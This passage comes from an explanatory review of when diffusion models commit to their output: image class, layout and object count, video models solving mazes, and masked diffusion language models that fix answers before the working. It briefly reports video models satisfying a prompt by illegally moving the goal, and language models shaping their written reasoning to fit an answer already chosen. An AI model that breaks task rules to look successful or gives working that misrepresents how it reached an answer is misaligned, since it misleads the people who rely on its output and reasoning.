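The order is the same in every row, but the noise sizes more than double from the strictest threshold to the loosest. So a claim that a model settles its subject at a particular step means little without the threshold used. The noise level at which the whole population splits is easier to measure, and it ranked the 45 pairs in nearly the same order (rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.88). But it did not show when a model settles its subject, because two reasonable ways of scoring how cat-like or dog-like a picture is put the split at noise levels that differed by a median factor of 4.5.

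Khilar also compared models with their training data. With a perfect network, a random sampler should separate two classes at the same noise level at which they become separable in real photographs with added noise. EDM passed this test, except that it drew some classes, such as horses, too often. DDPM, an influential model from 2020, drew frogs in 19 percent of its pictures instead of 10. Even after Khilar adjusted for these proportions, DDPM's classes separated at 0.80 times the noise level of the data (95 percent interval 0.66 to 0.93), which means that it committed to a class too late. This would be expected if the classes overlap more in DDPM's version of the data than in the real data.

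The comparison works only with a random sampler. On artificial data with a known answer, the random sampler gave the correct ratio of 1.00, while a deterministic one gave 1.36. The choice of sampler alone can therefore make a model appear to commit early.

CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and larger models might behave differently. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested two larger models in *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models*. They added a chosen amount of noise to clean pictures, had the model remove it without a class label or prompt, and checked whether the original subject came back. On a scale from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise), the subject began to change at about 0.5 for DiT-XL, which draws ImageNet classes. For Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the threshold was very close to 1, so a faint trace of the picture was enough to recover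 its subject. During generation, the subject would therefore settle almost at once.

Zhang and colleagues predict that stronger models settle their subject earlier, but leave testing this to future work. Two models are too few to show a trend, and these two use different formulas to mix image and noise, so part of the gap between them may come from the scale used to measure it.

They also restricted the models' attention so that each patch could use information only from its neighbours. The restricted models estimated the picture about as well as the full ones away from the critical noise level, but did worse near it. A patch of golden fur might belong to a retriever or a cat, and until the subject is settled, only the rest of the picture can show which. Once the subject is settled, the model can draw a dog's nose using little more than the surrounding head.

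### Where objects go

The initial noise settles much of the layout before the network runs. In an early demonstration, reported in *The Crystal Ball Hypothesis in diffusion models*, Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024) paired each of 20,000 initial noises with 25 prompts about five kinds of object and recorded where the object appeared. For nearly 10 percent of the noises, a sports ball appeared in almost the same place under all five prompts that asked for one.

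They traced this to small areas of the noise, which they named trigger patches. The same patch produced a bear under one prompt and a baseball glove under another, so it influenced where an object appeared but not what it was. When they copied trigger patches into other noise samples, most of them produced an object in the new location more often than a patch of fresh noise did (8 percent) or a patch copied from a random place (1 percent). Trigger patches were statistical outliers, with values unusual for random noise.

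Ban and colleagues then trained an object detector to predict objects' positions from the initial noise alone. It scored 0.325 on a standard measure where 1 is perfect. A detector trained on shuffled labels, which could learn only where objects usually appear, scored 0.201. The noise therefore carries information about position, though most of the first detector's score came from knowing where objects usually appear. Because the detector used only the noise, before the generator had computed anything, its result shows that the noise helps cause the layout, not that the generator had planned it.

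Evidence of something more like a plan has to come from inside the network. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, broke the activations of Stable Diffusion 1.4 into features for things such as apples and dogs, and checked where in the picture each feature was active. From the first of 50 steps, they predicted the area each object in the prompt would occupy. The overlap between the predicted and actual areas, divided by the total area the two covered, averaged about 0.26. For two shapes of equal size, that means about 40 percent of each lies inside the other.

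At that step, the network's estimate of the picture was an unrecognisable blur, so its activations contained a rough layout that its output did not yet show. Some of the 0.26 presumably reflects where objects usually appear in pictures, as in the shuffled test. Halfway through generation, the prediction was about as accurate as it would get.

Tinaz and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these features by strengthening those for "book", "bee" or "dog" in one quarter of the picture and suppressing them elsewhere. In the early steps, this moved the object to the chosen quarter. From the middle steps onwards, it no longer did. In one case, it turned a teacup in the target area into a book but left the original large book in place.

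The model settled style later than layout. Strengthening a "cartoon" feature early on rearranged the scene without making it a cartoon. Strengthening it halfway through gave the picture a cartoon look but left the objects in place. In the last steps, only minor texture changed.

The experiment used a deterministic sampler, so the layout was fixed from the start unless the researchers intervened, as they did to move the book. An early representation of a dog in the lower left, which causes a dog to appear there, comes close to Hanna and Ameisen's definition of forward planning. However, the interventions had to be strong, and the experiment covered only three kinds of object. It also did not test for backward planning, in which the model would arrange the rest of the scene to suit the dog.

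### How many objects appear

The evidence on number is less consistent. In *Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) further trained FLUX.1-dev, an image model from the company Black Forest Labs, on 5,000 artificial pictures of 1 to 50 objects against a grey background. They then generated 300,000 pictures by combining each of 100 initial noises with 3,000 prompts. Each noise tended to produce a particular number of objects. When the prompts asked for between 30 and 50 objects, about half of the pictures clustered around these numbers, regardless of the number requested. With the same noise, objects also appeared in nearly the same positions under different prompts. Zhao and colleagues concluded that the noise influences the number of objects more than the prompt does.

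In *Same Layout, Different Count*, Yue and Vance (2026) tested five models without further training and found that the noise explains the layout better than the requested number does. They changed the number in the prompt while keeping the noise the same, then paid people who had not seen the requests to count the objects in 3,088 pictures. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, for requests from 2 to 8, the larger request gave more objects in 80 percent of the pairs of pictures whose counts differed. For requests from 12 to 25, it did so in 57 percent, where chance would give 50 percent.

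For these larger requests, changing the number in the prompt but keeping the same seed left the layout mostly unchanged. The correlation between small grey versions of the two pictures was 0.70, compared with 0.10 when the seed changed. But the number of objects drawn changed about as much as it did with a new seed, and in no consistent direction, so the starting noise had not fixed the count.

In one experiment, researchers separated the starting noise into coarse and fine structure, kept the coarse part and redrew the rest, which replaced 98 percent of the noise's variance. The layout survived as well as it did when the researchers changed the number in the prompt, but the number of objects drawn shifted about two-thirds as much as it had with that change. The composition depends on a small, coarse share of the noise, while the number of objects depends on details too fine to affect the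 layout.

The number in the prompt did reach the network. A simple formula applied to the model's encoding of the text could tell whether an unseen large number was larger or smaller than another 89 percent of the time. The researchers amplified the number, adjusted the network's weights and rewarded it for correct small counts, but none of this gave large numbers a clear effect in the right direction. So if someone asks for twenty-five desks and gets fourteen, the number they requested does not explain why the model drew fourteen. As with the rhyme information at the line break in Qwen3-32B, a probe can read the number, but the model does not use it.

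### Prompt, noise and early guidance

A prompt controls the subject of an image more reliably than its arrangement. Ban and colleagues asked for an object "on the right side" while using noise that had, on the left, a strong trigger patch, which is a region that tends to produce an object. The object appeared on the right in 35.0 percent of images and on the left in 32.5 percent. When the trigger patch was on the right, the object appeared there in 63.5 percent. Longer prompts do not solve the problem. When Zhao and colleagues trained their model with prompts that listed every object separately, the share of images with the exact number of objects rose only from 20.0 to 25.8 percent.

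Choosing the noise has a larger effect. Ban and colleagues raised the success rate from 57.08 to 83.64 percent by searching for noise with a trigger patch in the requested place. Zhao and colleagues raised the rate of exact counts from 20.0 to 85.3 percent by weakening the noise inside boxes, one for each requested object, and training the model on such noise. Xia, Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Consistent Image Layout Editing with Diffusion Models*, use a similar method to rearrange an existing photograph. They paste its objects into their new positions on a blank background, convert the result into noise and blend it with random noise.

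Yue and Vance started Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from a noisy grid that already contained the requested number of copies of the object. People counted the right number in 59 percent of the pictures, compared with 4 percent when only the prompt contained the number. When the prompt asked for a different number than the grid contained, three models kept the grid's number in 50 to 64 percent of pictures, after allowing for chance, and drew the requested number in at most 3.5 percent. The prompt could still change the kind of object. When it named a different object of similar shape, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium repainted most of the grid as that object in 75 percent of pictures. The method lowered image quality, so Yue and Vance treat it as an experiment, not a recommended technique.

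Someone who types a prompt and accepts a random seed has none of this control over the layout, which matters if they claim to have foreseen the picture. They can, however, reuse the seed to repeat a result. With a deterministic sampler, they can also keep the seed of a composition they like and change the wording, and the composition will often remain.

Whether a change made during generation works depends on when it is made. Yue and Vance swapped the number in the prompt for a few steps at a time in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and two other models. Swapping in a small number shifted the object count towards that number only in the first few steps, and correcting the prompt later did not fix the count. Xia and colleagues likewise push objects towards their target positions only in the early steps.

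The most common tool of this kind is classifier-free guidance. At each step, the program runs the network with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference:

guided estimate = estimate without prompt + w × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

A larger w gives the prompt more weight. Handke and colleagues found that guidance throughout generation makes the model settle on a class at earlier, noisier steps, and that this affects classes like the tiger shark most. When they applied guidance only in the interval that gave the best FID score, it had little effect on the choice of class, which the model had mostly settled by then, and mainly refined the picture within that class. To change the subject, guidance therefore has to act before the model settles on one, but it can start later if the aim is to improve the rendering.

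Early intervention is not always enough. Khilar corrected EDM's surplus of horses by nudging every step towards even class proportions. One round removed about half of the imbalance. A second reduced it to the level expected from chance when measured with one classifier, but some remained when measured with an independent one. Image quality did not suffer. In a toy version with six artificial classes, nudging only the noisy early steps or only the cleaner later steps achieved part of the correction. Khilar could not establish which steps matter on CIFAR-10.

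### What newer models have improved

The newest models tested by Yue and Vance respond to larger requested numbers than the older ones do. The table shows how often requesting more objects produced more of them from the same noise (0.5 means no relation) and how often the number was exactly right.

| Model | Order, requests 2–8 | Order, requests 12–25 | Exact count, requests 12–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
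| FLUX.1-dev | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.80 | 0.57 | 4% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.89 | 0.65 | 3% |
| FLUX.2 [klein] | 0.89 | 0.73 | 13% |
| Qwen-Image | 0.99 | 0.78 | 21% |

The share of exactly correct counts understates the improvement. Yue and Vance simulated an estimator that aims for the requested number but is typically off by a factor of about 1.35 to 1.6. It was exactly right only 5 to 7 percent of the time, but it put pairs of requests from 12 to 25 in the right order 72 to 80 percent of the time. FLUX.2 [klein] and Qwen-Image fall in that range, so they seem to treat "twenty-five" as a rough quantity, whereas Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium treats it as little more than "many".

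FLUX.2 [klein] and Qwen-Image read the prompt with a Qwen language model, while the older three use text encoders called CLIP and T5, or CLIP alone. This may partly explain the difference, but the models also differ in many other ways that the experiment did not separate. Model size and training data alone don't seem to explain it. Zhao and colleagues trained models of 2.5 to 12 billion parameters on up to 500,000 counted pictures, and exact accuracy stayed below 23 percent.

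The improvement also has a limit. FLUX.2 [klein] and Qwen-Image both handled requests for thirty objects worse than requests for twenty-five or fewer. Near that limit, redrawing only the fine part of the noise changed the count about four-fifths as much as changing the requested number did. For small requests, it changed the count half as much or less.

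## Video models solving mazes

A maze makes a plan easy to see, because the model's answer is the route a character takes, and a simple program can check the route. Researchers give a video model a written instruction and a picture of the maze as the first frame, and the model generates a short video of the character walking to the goal. Most of these models are diffusion models that denoise all the frames together, so at every step the network works on the end of the walk as well as the beginning, which a language model writing from left to right cannot do.

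### Reading the route from an unfinished video

In *Video Models Reason Early*, Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky (2026) used mazes of 4×4 to 10×10 cells from Frozen Lake, a game in which an elf has to reach a gift without stepping on frozen lakes. Their main model, Wan2.2-14B, makes a five-second video in 40 denoising steps. At each step, they turned the network's current estimate of the finished video into viewable frames to see where the elf went.

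In this family of models, the noisy state is x = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·ε, where x₀ is the clean video, ε is noise, and t falls from 1 to 0 during generation. The network predicts v, the difference ε − x₀, and a subtraction then gives its estimate of the clean video:

estimate = x − t·v

Suppose one value in the clean video is 0.8 and the noise there is −0.4. At t = 0.9, the noisy value is 0.1 × 0.8 − 0.9 × 0.4 = −0.28. A perfect prediction of v would be −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2, and subtracting 0.9 × v from the noisy value gives −0.28 + 0.9 × 1.2 = 0.8, the clean value. A real network can't separate the noise from the video this well, so its early estimates are blurred, but they are often clear enough to show a route.

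To compare routes, the researchers mapped where movement happened by counting how many pixels in each cell differed from the background over the whole video. They compared the map at each step with the final one using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the movement is distributed identically and 0 when there is no overlap. On 163 mazes of 4×4 cells, the similarity averaged 0.93 after 5 of the 40 steps and was nearly 1 after 10.

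The 0.93 is an average similarity between the routes at step 5 and the final routes, not the share of routes that were final by then. It leaves room for a fair number of small changes, because two routes that differ in one cell have a similarity of 5/6, or 0.83, if the elf moves equally in each of six cells. The map also ignores the order in which the elf visits the cells. Still, videos of the same maze made from different seeds had a similarity of only about 0.32, so the early routes were much closer to the final ones than chance would explain.

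The sampler adds no fresh noise, so the seed determines the route before the first step, as it determines the layout of a still picture. The match at step 5 shows only that the route becomes visible early. To test whether the model had committed to that route, Newman and colleagues took the estimate at a given step, mixed it with fresh noise and let generation continue. The new routes differed from the old ones by at most 25 percent (one minus the similarity), compared with 68 percent for routes from different seeds. The fresh noise replaced everything except the estimate, so the estimate must have carried most of the route forward, which makes the early route a cause of the final one.

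The video is also still almost all noise after step 5 of 40. In Newman and colleagues' settings, the noise level is t = 5u/(1 + 4u), where u falls from 1 to 0 in roughly even steps. After step 5, u is about 0.875 and t is about 0.97, so the clean video has a weight of only about 0.03 in the mixture. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium likewise recovered a picture's subject from a faint trace of the picture.

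An 8-step version of a second model, HunyuanVideo-1.5, showed the same pattern. Both models settled most of the route in the first 10 to 15 percent of generation. Larger mazes seem to take longer, since the researchers got better results on them by waiting until step 10 or 15 before judging a route.

### Choosing among early drafts

If a bad route is visible after 5 steps, a program can discard it and save the other 35. The usual way to improve a model's answers is to generate several complete videos and keep the best. Newman and colleagues instead start many videos, check each one early, and finish only the most promising. With a budget of B denoising steps, T steps for a complete video, a check after τ steps and K videos to finish, the number of candidates is

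N = (B − K × T)/τ + K

rounded down if necessary. For a budget of 400 steps, a check at step 5 and one video to finish, this gives (400 − 40)/5 + 1 = 73. The 72 rejected videos cost 5 steps each and the finished one costs 40. Without the early check, the same budget would pay for 10 videos.

A small program does the checking. It has the positions of the elf, the gift and the lakes, but not the correct route, and it scores each unfinished video by how far the elf gets:

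score = 1 − (final distance to the gift)/(starting distance to the gift) − 0.5 × (share of frames spent on a lake)

The distances ignore obstacles. A video in which the elf reaches the gift legally scores 1, and one in which it legally covers half the distance scores 0.5. A video in which the elf reaches the gift but spends 40 percent of the frames on a lake scores 0.8. A legal solution always ranks first, but if no candidate solves the maze legally, the program can rank a forbidden shortcut above a legal route that stops halfway.

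For their main results, the researchers finished generating the two best candidate videos for each maze and counted the maze as solved if either was correct. The table shows the percentage of mazes Wan2.2-14B solved. The last column adds chaining, a method that uses up to three times the budget.

| Grid | Complete videos only, 400 steps | Early screening, 400 steps | Screening and chaining, up to 1,200 steps |
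|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 86.8 | 98.7 | 98.7 |
| 6×6 | 43.6 | 55.1 | 88.5 |
| 8×8 | 22.1 | 33.8 | 46.8 |
| 10×10 | 9.9 | 19.7 | 22.5 |

Screening improved the results by about 10 to 12 percentage points on every grid. On average, 120 steps with screening did as well as 400 without it. The saving in time is smaller, because the program has to decode each unfinished video to check it. At equal accuracy, screening was 3.2 times as fast on 4×4 mazes but only 1.1 times as fast on 10×10 mazes, where the check came at step 15.

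Screening has an advantage over steering as a way to control the output. It does not interfere with the network, so it cannot push the model into a state it would never reach by itself. It only requires a way to judge rough drafts. A program can do this for mazes, and for other videos a person could look through blurred drafts and finish the one whose movement they prefer. Adding fresh noise to a draft with a bad route is a worse use of compute, because the route will probably stay the same.

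Screening can only select from the videos the model produces. Newman and colleagues built mazes in which the gift was two cells from the elf but a wall of lakes forced a long detour. On two 4×4 mazes, where the detour took 8 moves, 29 percent of videos were correct, and screening found a correct one for each maze. On a 6×6 grid, where the detour took 12 moves, no video succeeded, so screening had no correct video to select. In four other mazes, the gift was right next to the elf, behind a single lake. The legal route took only 4 or 5 moves, but just 6 percent of videos followed it, and screening solved one of the four mazes.

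Changing what the model produces requires training, and the early steps also matter most there. *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* (2026) reports that models plan motion in the first 10 percent of denoising steps. Its method changes how a video model encodes positions, then trains the model further, with 90 percent of the extra training spent on those early steps. Objects followed distorted paths when that share was half or less, and the videos looked worse when it was too high because the model lost some of its ability to fill in detail.

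### Routes too long for one video

The length of the route largely determined whether Wan2.2-14B could solve a maze. It reliably solved mazes with routes of up to 9 moves on any grid, but beyond 12 moves it succeeded less than 10 percent of the time, even with screening. On 8×8 mazes, the correlation between route length and success was −0.81. The number of lakes had almost no effect.

Newman and colleagues suggest that the five-second video is too short for the elf to walk that far. If so, the limit reveals little about how far ahead the model can plan. On the easiest grids, most of Wan2.2's failures fit this explanation, because the elf followed a plausible route but ran out of time.

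When the route was too long, the model sometimes failed in a different way, by moving the gift closer to the elf or adding a second elf beside the gift. In the 4×4 mazes with the 8-move detour, the gift moved in 80 percent of the failures. These videos ended with the elf touching the gift, as the prompt asked, but only by breaking the rules.

This resembles backward planning, in which a model's representation of the ending shapes what comes before it. On that reading, the gift moved so that the elf could reach it, even though this ruined the solution. The evidence is weaker than for the word "like" in Claude's couplet, because Newman and colleagues did not change the ending inside the model and check whether the gift stayed put. Alternatively, the model may often fail to keep objects in place, and some of these failures may happen to bring the gift nearer. Even in mazes that needed only one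 or two moves, 40 percent of videos failed, and a third of those failures involved a moving gift.

Chaining deals with the time limit by joining several videos. The program finds the last legal position in each promising video, picks the position closest to the gift, and starts the next video from that frame. It runs up to three rounds, each with a new search of 400 steps. On routes of 10 to 13 moves, the model solved 7.3 percent of mazes when it generated only complete videos, 16.4 percent with screening, and 67.3 percent with both screening and chaining. On routes of 14 or more moves, chaining raised the rate only from 2.4 to 14.6 percent, because mistakes accumulated from one video to the next.

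The rise from 7 to 67 percent therefore reflects up to three times as much computation, as well as help from a program that can tell legal positions from illegal ones. It also comes from no longer generating the whole route in one video. Each video in the chain usually covers 6 to 10 cells, and while the model generates the first one, the rest of the route does not yet exist in any form. The checking program determines where each video's part of the route ends.

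### Whether later denoising steps correct mistakes

Newman and colleagues found that most of the denoising process only sharpens a route the model has already settled on. In *Demystifying Video Reasoning*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) give the later steps a larger role. They argue that a video model's reasoning unfolds across denoising steps, since every step processes all the frames at once. Earlier researchers had proposed that it unfolds from frame to frame, much as a language model reasons sentence by sentence. Wang and colleagues mainly studied VBVR-Wan2.2, a version of Wan2.2 trained further on videos of solved puzzles.

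In the early steps, the model's estimates often showed several answers at once. For example, a robot took both the upper and lower routes through a maze, and the lower route gradually became dominant. The researchers inspected 200 examples by hand and found such overlapping answers in 72 percent. They interpret this as the model exploring alternatives and discarding the worse ones.

A simpler explanation is averaging. Early estimates are averages of possible outputs, and the average of two routes is a picture showing both faintly, which a network could produce without comparing them. Wang and colleagues reply that the overlapping answers make sense for the task, unlike ordinary blur, and are more common in the model with extra training. But an average of sensible answers would also make sense, and a model that has learned more about puzzles would have more sensible answers to average.

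They also replaced all the frames with pure noise at a single denoising step, and the model's average score on a set of reasoning tasks fell from 0.685 out of 1 to below 0.3. When they instead replaced a single frame with noise at every step, the score fell much less. They conclude that the denoising steps matter more than the frames.

The comparison is uneven, however, because the first kind of damage erases everything generated so far, while the second leaves the neighbouring frames intact, so the network can reconstruct the missing one. Erasing the state halfway through would probably ruin any diffusion output, whether or not it required reasoning, because the remaining steps remove only part of the new noise. The damage was greatest around steps 20 to 30. We would expect this even if the model settled on its answer much earlier, because noise added at the start acts as a new seed, while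 noise added in the middle leaves too few steps to build a new answer.

Another of their experiments is better evidence against reasoning from frame to frame. The model normally produces about 100 frames. Reducing this to 17 lowered the score only from 0.685 to 0.663, and with 5 frames it was still 0.619. If each frame were a step in the reasoning, removing most of them should have lowered the score more.

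Wang and colleagues also report that the model corrects itself. In one example, its first estimate showed the wrong number of cubes in the wrong arrangement, and after several steps both were right. They compare such cases to the "aha moments" in which language models abandon a wrong approach and start again. They give examples but no rate, and anyone who searches a large set of videos for corrections will find some even if they are rare.

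He, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how rare they are in *VGI-Bench*. The benchmark's tasks use realistic scenes, such as a toy car driving through a maze or a bag to be packed with suitable objects. The researchers ran 117 examples on four open models, including VBVR-Wan2.2, and decoded the unfinished videos at several steps. For each pair of successive steps, they recorded whether the answer was readable and whether it had changed. The table gives the results as percentages.

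| Steps compared | Unreadable | Unchanged | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 69.2 | 17.9 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 9.4 |
| 2 and 3 | 41.9 | 49.6 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 7.7 |
| 3 and 4 | 22.2 | 70.1 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 6.8 |
| 4 and 10 | 6.8 | 69.2 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 23.1 |
| 10 and 20 | 0.0 | 75.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.8 |
| 20 and 40 | 0.0 | 90.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.4 |

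These percentages mean that two of the 702 pairs changed from a wrong answer to a right one and five changed from right to wrong. After step 4, there were 67 changes from one wrong answer to another and no corrections. As He and colleagues point out, the models solve few of these tasks, so a changed answer would usually be wrong anyway. But if even one change in ten had led to the right answer, there should have been about seven corrections after step 4.

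Models seem to commit early to short routes, but the table shows that some other answers remain unsettled until halfway through generation. A quarter of the answers changed between steps 10 and 20, whereas Newman and colleagues found that routes had almost stopped changing by step 10. Their small mazes are much simpler than folding a flat pattern into a solid or untangling cables, and the two teams measured change differently.

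In a separate experiment, He and colleagues wrote the full solution into the prompt. For a maze, this was a list of moves such as "down, down, right, right, right, down". The three models they tested improved only modestly, and HunyuanVideo-1.5 hardly at all. The list should have fixed the problem if the only difficulty was finding the route, so the models also have trouble following a route they are given. This means a user can't always fix a bad video by describing the right one.

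### Why more steps may not help

In *The Seriality Gap in Video Diffusion Models*, Diaz Chao, Preechakul and colleagues (2026) offer a reason why denoising steps do so little to improve an answer. They trained models to predict how identical balls bounce around a box. A formula gives the position of a single ball at any later time, but with five balls, each collision changes the ones that follow, so a program has to compute them in order.

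Models that denoised all the frames together became less accurate as the five-ball videos got longer, but not as the one-ball videos did, so length alone did not cause the drop. Using more denoising steps helped up to about 50, but going up to 200 gave no consistent further improvement. Adding layers to the network and generating the frames in order also helped.

The mathematical argument starts from the same averaging that produces overlapping routes. If the first few frames allow only one continuation, the average of the possible videos is that one video, however heavy the noise. An ideal network would therefore have to work out every collision in its first pass, and later steps would add nothing. But a real network has a fixed number of layers, and a long enough chain of collisions needs more successive calculations than one pass can perform. This may be why the first 50 steps were still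 useful.

A model solving a puzzle with one solution is in much the same position. The network processes the final frames at every step, but what they should contain depends on a chain of moves that the network has to complete in a single pass.

### Producing the frames in order

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ViDecide*, compared the two approaches on puzzles in which every move affects the next. In Sokoban, for instance, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares, and a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out. In FlowFree, the player connects pairs of coloured dots with lines that must not cross. The researchers trained two versions of the same model, Wan2.2-5B, on the same solved puzzles. One version denoised all the frames together, while the other finished denoising each frame before starting the next. A video counted as correct only if it reached the goal and every move obeyed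 the rules.

They also tested a mixed method from *S2PD* (2026), which sets up the video's structure in order while the noise is high, then refines the details of all frames together. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved.

| Task | All frames together | Structure in order, details together | Frames in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowFree | 1.1 | 68.1 | 77.9 |
| Sokoban | 50.8 | 75.7 | 83.0 |
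| Six planning puzzles | 22.3 | 64.5 | 74.8 |
| Robot moving blocks | 42.6 | 62.9 | 70.1 |

Most failures of the version that denoised all the frames together were illegal moves. The version that generated frames in order had another advantage: its videos could be as long as the puzzle required, because it stopped once it produced a frame with a red border, which marked the end of a solution. The mixed method did far better than joint denoising even though its videos had a fixed length, which suggests that generating frames in order accounts for much of the gain.

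Zhang and colleagues then varied how much of the training took place at high noise, where the next move is hidden and the network has to infer it. The ordered model solved 46.8 percent of FlowFree puzzles with no extra emphasis on high noise and 77.9 percent with strong emphasis. On the robot tasks, where the model worked in longer blocks of frames, the success rate rose from 2.6 to 73.9 percent. These results fit the finding that video models determine a movement early in denoising and its appearance in the remaining steps.

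Noise still influenced which move the model made, and the researchers used this to correct its mistakes. When a video failed, they went back to shortly before the mistake and generated new continuations until one succeeded. They then trained the model to turn the noise that had produced the bad move into the good one. The average chance of the good move under fresh noise rose from 43.8 to 67.9 percent at 149 points where a failed Sokoban video and a successful one diverged. All these changes together raised the average success rate over four sets of tasks from 23.3 percent with standard training to 83.8 percent, so this larger improvement can't be credited to the order alone.

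Mazes are an exception. Zhang and colleagues left them out of the main comparison because every method solved more than 98 percent of them after training. In *Hierarchical Denoising For Multi-Step Visual Reasoning*, Qian, Chi and colleagues (2026) found that producing frames in order can even make a model worse at mazes. Joint denoising solved 90 percent of them, while a model that produced the frames in order solved 12 percent. This model often took a wrong turn early and could not revise the frames it had already produced.

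The difference probably comes from what the first move depends on. Walking through a maze doesn't change the walls, so a model can find the whole route from the still picture, and it may need to use the exit's position to choose the first turn. Bachmann and Nagarajan's path puzzle has the same difficulty. In Sokoban, each push changes which moves are possible, so working in order lets the model base each move on the current state. Diaz Chao and colleagues likewise warn that producing frames in order won't help with every maze or puzzle, because the reasoning steps need not follow the order of the frames.

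Having the whole video in view therefore lets a model fit its first move to the ending, but doesn't make it work out the consequences of each move in between. However, Qian and colleagues found that joint denoising also did better on Sokoban, with 90 percent against 40 percent for producing frames in order, the reverse of Zhang and colleagues' result. Both teams started from Wan2.2-5B, but they used different puzzles, training methods and ways of producing frames in order, any of which may explain the contradiction.

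Qian and colleagues propose a compromise in which the model first makes a rough, still noisy outline of the entire video, then adds finer levels, and produces the finished frames in order only at the last level. Because the outline remains noisy, it can be compatible with several routes until the finer levels narrow them to one. This model solved 78 percent of the mazes. Over six kinds of puzzle, it averaged 60 percent, the same as joint denoising, compared with 34 percent for the model that produced its frames in order without an outline.

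## Diffusion language models that fix the answer before the reasoning

A video model that denoises all its frames together can fit the first move to the last frame. A masked diffusion language model also works on a whole passage at once, but it fills in a few words at a time, and in most such models a word stays once it is in place. The finished text doesn't show the order in which the words were filled in, so even when the reasoning comes before the answer on the page, the model may have filled in the answer first.

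### Which guesses the decoder keeps

At each step, a masked model guesses a token for every blank position in the text. The decoder commonly keeps the most probable guesses, up to a quota. *Fast at the Frontier, Wrong at the Fallback* (Makarov, Xu and Kang, 2026) studies another rule, which fills every blank whose best guess has a probability of at least 0.9. If no guess is that probable, a fallback fills only the blank with the most probable guess.

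Most of this research uses two open models: LLaDA-8B, trained from scratch as a diffusion model, and Dream-7B, which began as an autoregressive model. Their standard decoders never change a token once they have kept it. DiffusionGemma can replace a token it has accepted until it finishes the current block of 256 tokens.

### How an answer can come before its working

Suppose the question is "A baker makes 3 trays of 12 rolls and sells 5. How many are left?" The finished text should read "3 × 12 = 36, and 36 − 5 = 31. The answer is 31." The stock phrase "The answer is" goes in first because it is easy to predict. The first word of the explanation is harder to predict, since "3", "There" and "First" would all fit, and the most likely token might have a probability of only 0.35. Fewer tokens could fill the blank after "The answer is", so the network might give 0.50 to "31", 0.30 to "36" and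 the rest to other numbers.

These invented figures show how the rule works. No guess has a probability of at least 0.9, so the decoder fills in the most probable one, "31", before any of the working. The number is more probable than any opening word because it has fewer plausible alternatives. If the decoder had filled in "36 − 5 =" first, the same network might have given "31" a probability of 0.99.

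Waiting would matter more if the first pass had given "36" a probability of 0.45 and "31" 0.40. The decoder would then have permanently filled in "36", and the working would have had to leave out the sale or contradict the last line. In either case, the final number is already there when the model writes the working, so the model can shape the working to reach it, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku worked back from a result its user had suggested.

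### What a model "knows" at the halfway point

A diffusion language model's guess at the answer may be right well before the decoder fills it in. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding*, ran LLaDA-8B on GSM8K (school maths word problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions). They recorded the first step at which the network's most probable answer tokens were correct. In the best case, this happened within the first half of the steps for 97 percent of GSM8K problems and 99 percent of MMLU questions. The table shows how much the GSM8K figure depends on the decoder.

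| Decoder | Correct guess by a quarter of the steps | Correct guess by half of the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the most confident guesses, in blocks of 32 tokens | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| The same, with "Answer:" added to the canvas | 59.7% | 75.8% |
| Keeps guesses at random, in one block of 256 | 88.5% | 97.2% |

The models "know" the answer early only in a narrow sense. The percentages cover only runs whose final output contained the correct answer, so they leave out every problem on which an early guess was wrong and stayed wrong. A run is also counted as having the answer from the first time its guess was correct, even if the guess later changed before changing back. Someone who didn't already have the correct answer couldn't have told which early guesses to trust.

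The large difference between the first and last rows also has two possible causes, because the researchers changed both the block length and the rule for keeping guesses. In a separate comparison by Li and colleagues, the random rule scored lower than keeping the most confident guesses, at 63.8 percent against 71.3 percent.

Their early-stopping method, Prophet, is a more practical test because it doesn't use the correct answer. At each step, it compares the network's scores for the best and second-best tokens at each position in the answer. Early in the run, it stops only if the average gap is at least 7.5, which makes the best token roughly 1,800 times as probable as the second-best. Late in the run, it stops at a gap of 2.5, which makes the best token about 12 times as probable. Once it stops, the decoder fills all the remaining blanks at once.

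On GSM8K, Prophet stopped LLaDA-8B after about 160 of 256 steps on average, with 77.9 percent accuracy, compared with 77.1 percent for the full run. Dream-7B, which Li and colleagues used only in these speed tests, kept its accuracy while running 1.71 times as fast. So the answer is often settled well before the end, but Prophet has to detect when this has happened, and it saved less than half of the steps.

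### How often the answer comes first

A correct guess that is still open differs from an answer that the decoder has fixed. To measure when answers become fixed, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Answer First, Reason Later*, recorded the step at which each token went onto the canvas for good and divided it by the total number of steps. They then calculated an order gap:

g = (median time of the answer's tokens) − (median time of the reasoning's tokens)

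If the decoder fixes the answer at step 4 of 20 and the middle token of the reasoning at step 12, the gap g is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. A negative gap means the decoder fixed the answer first.

On 1,069 GSM8K problems, LLaDA-8B fixed the answer before the reasoning in 15.9 percent of its responses when the prompt specified only the wording of the final line. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised that share to 24.5 percent and lowered accuracy from 76.9 to 74.3 percent. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the model fixed the answer first in 73.9 percent of responses.

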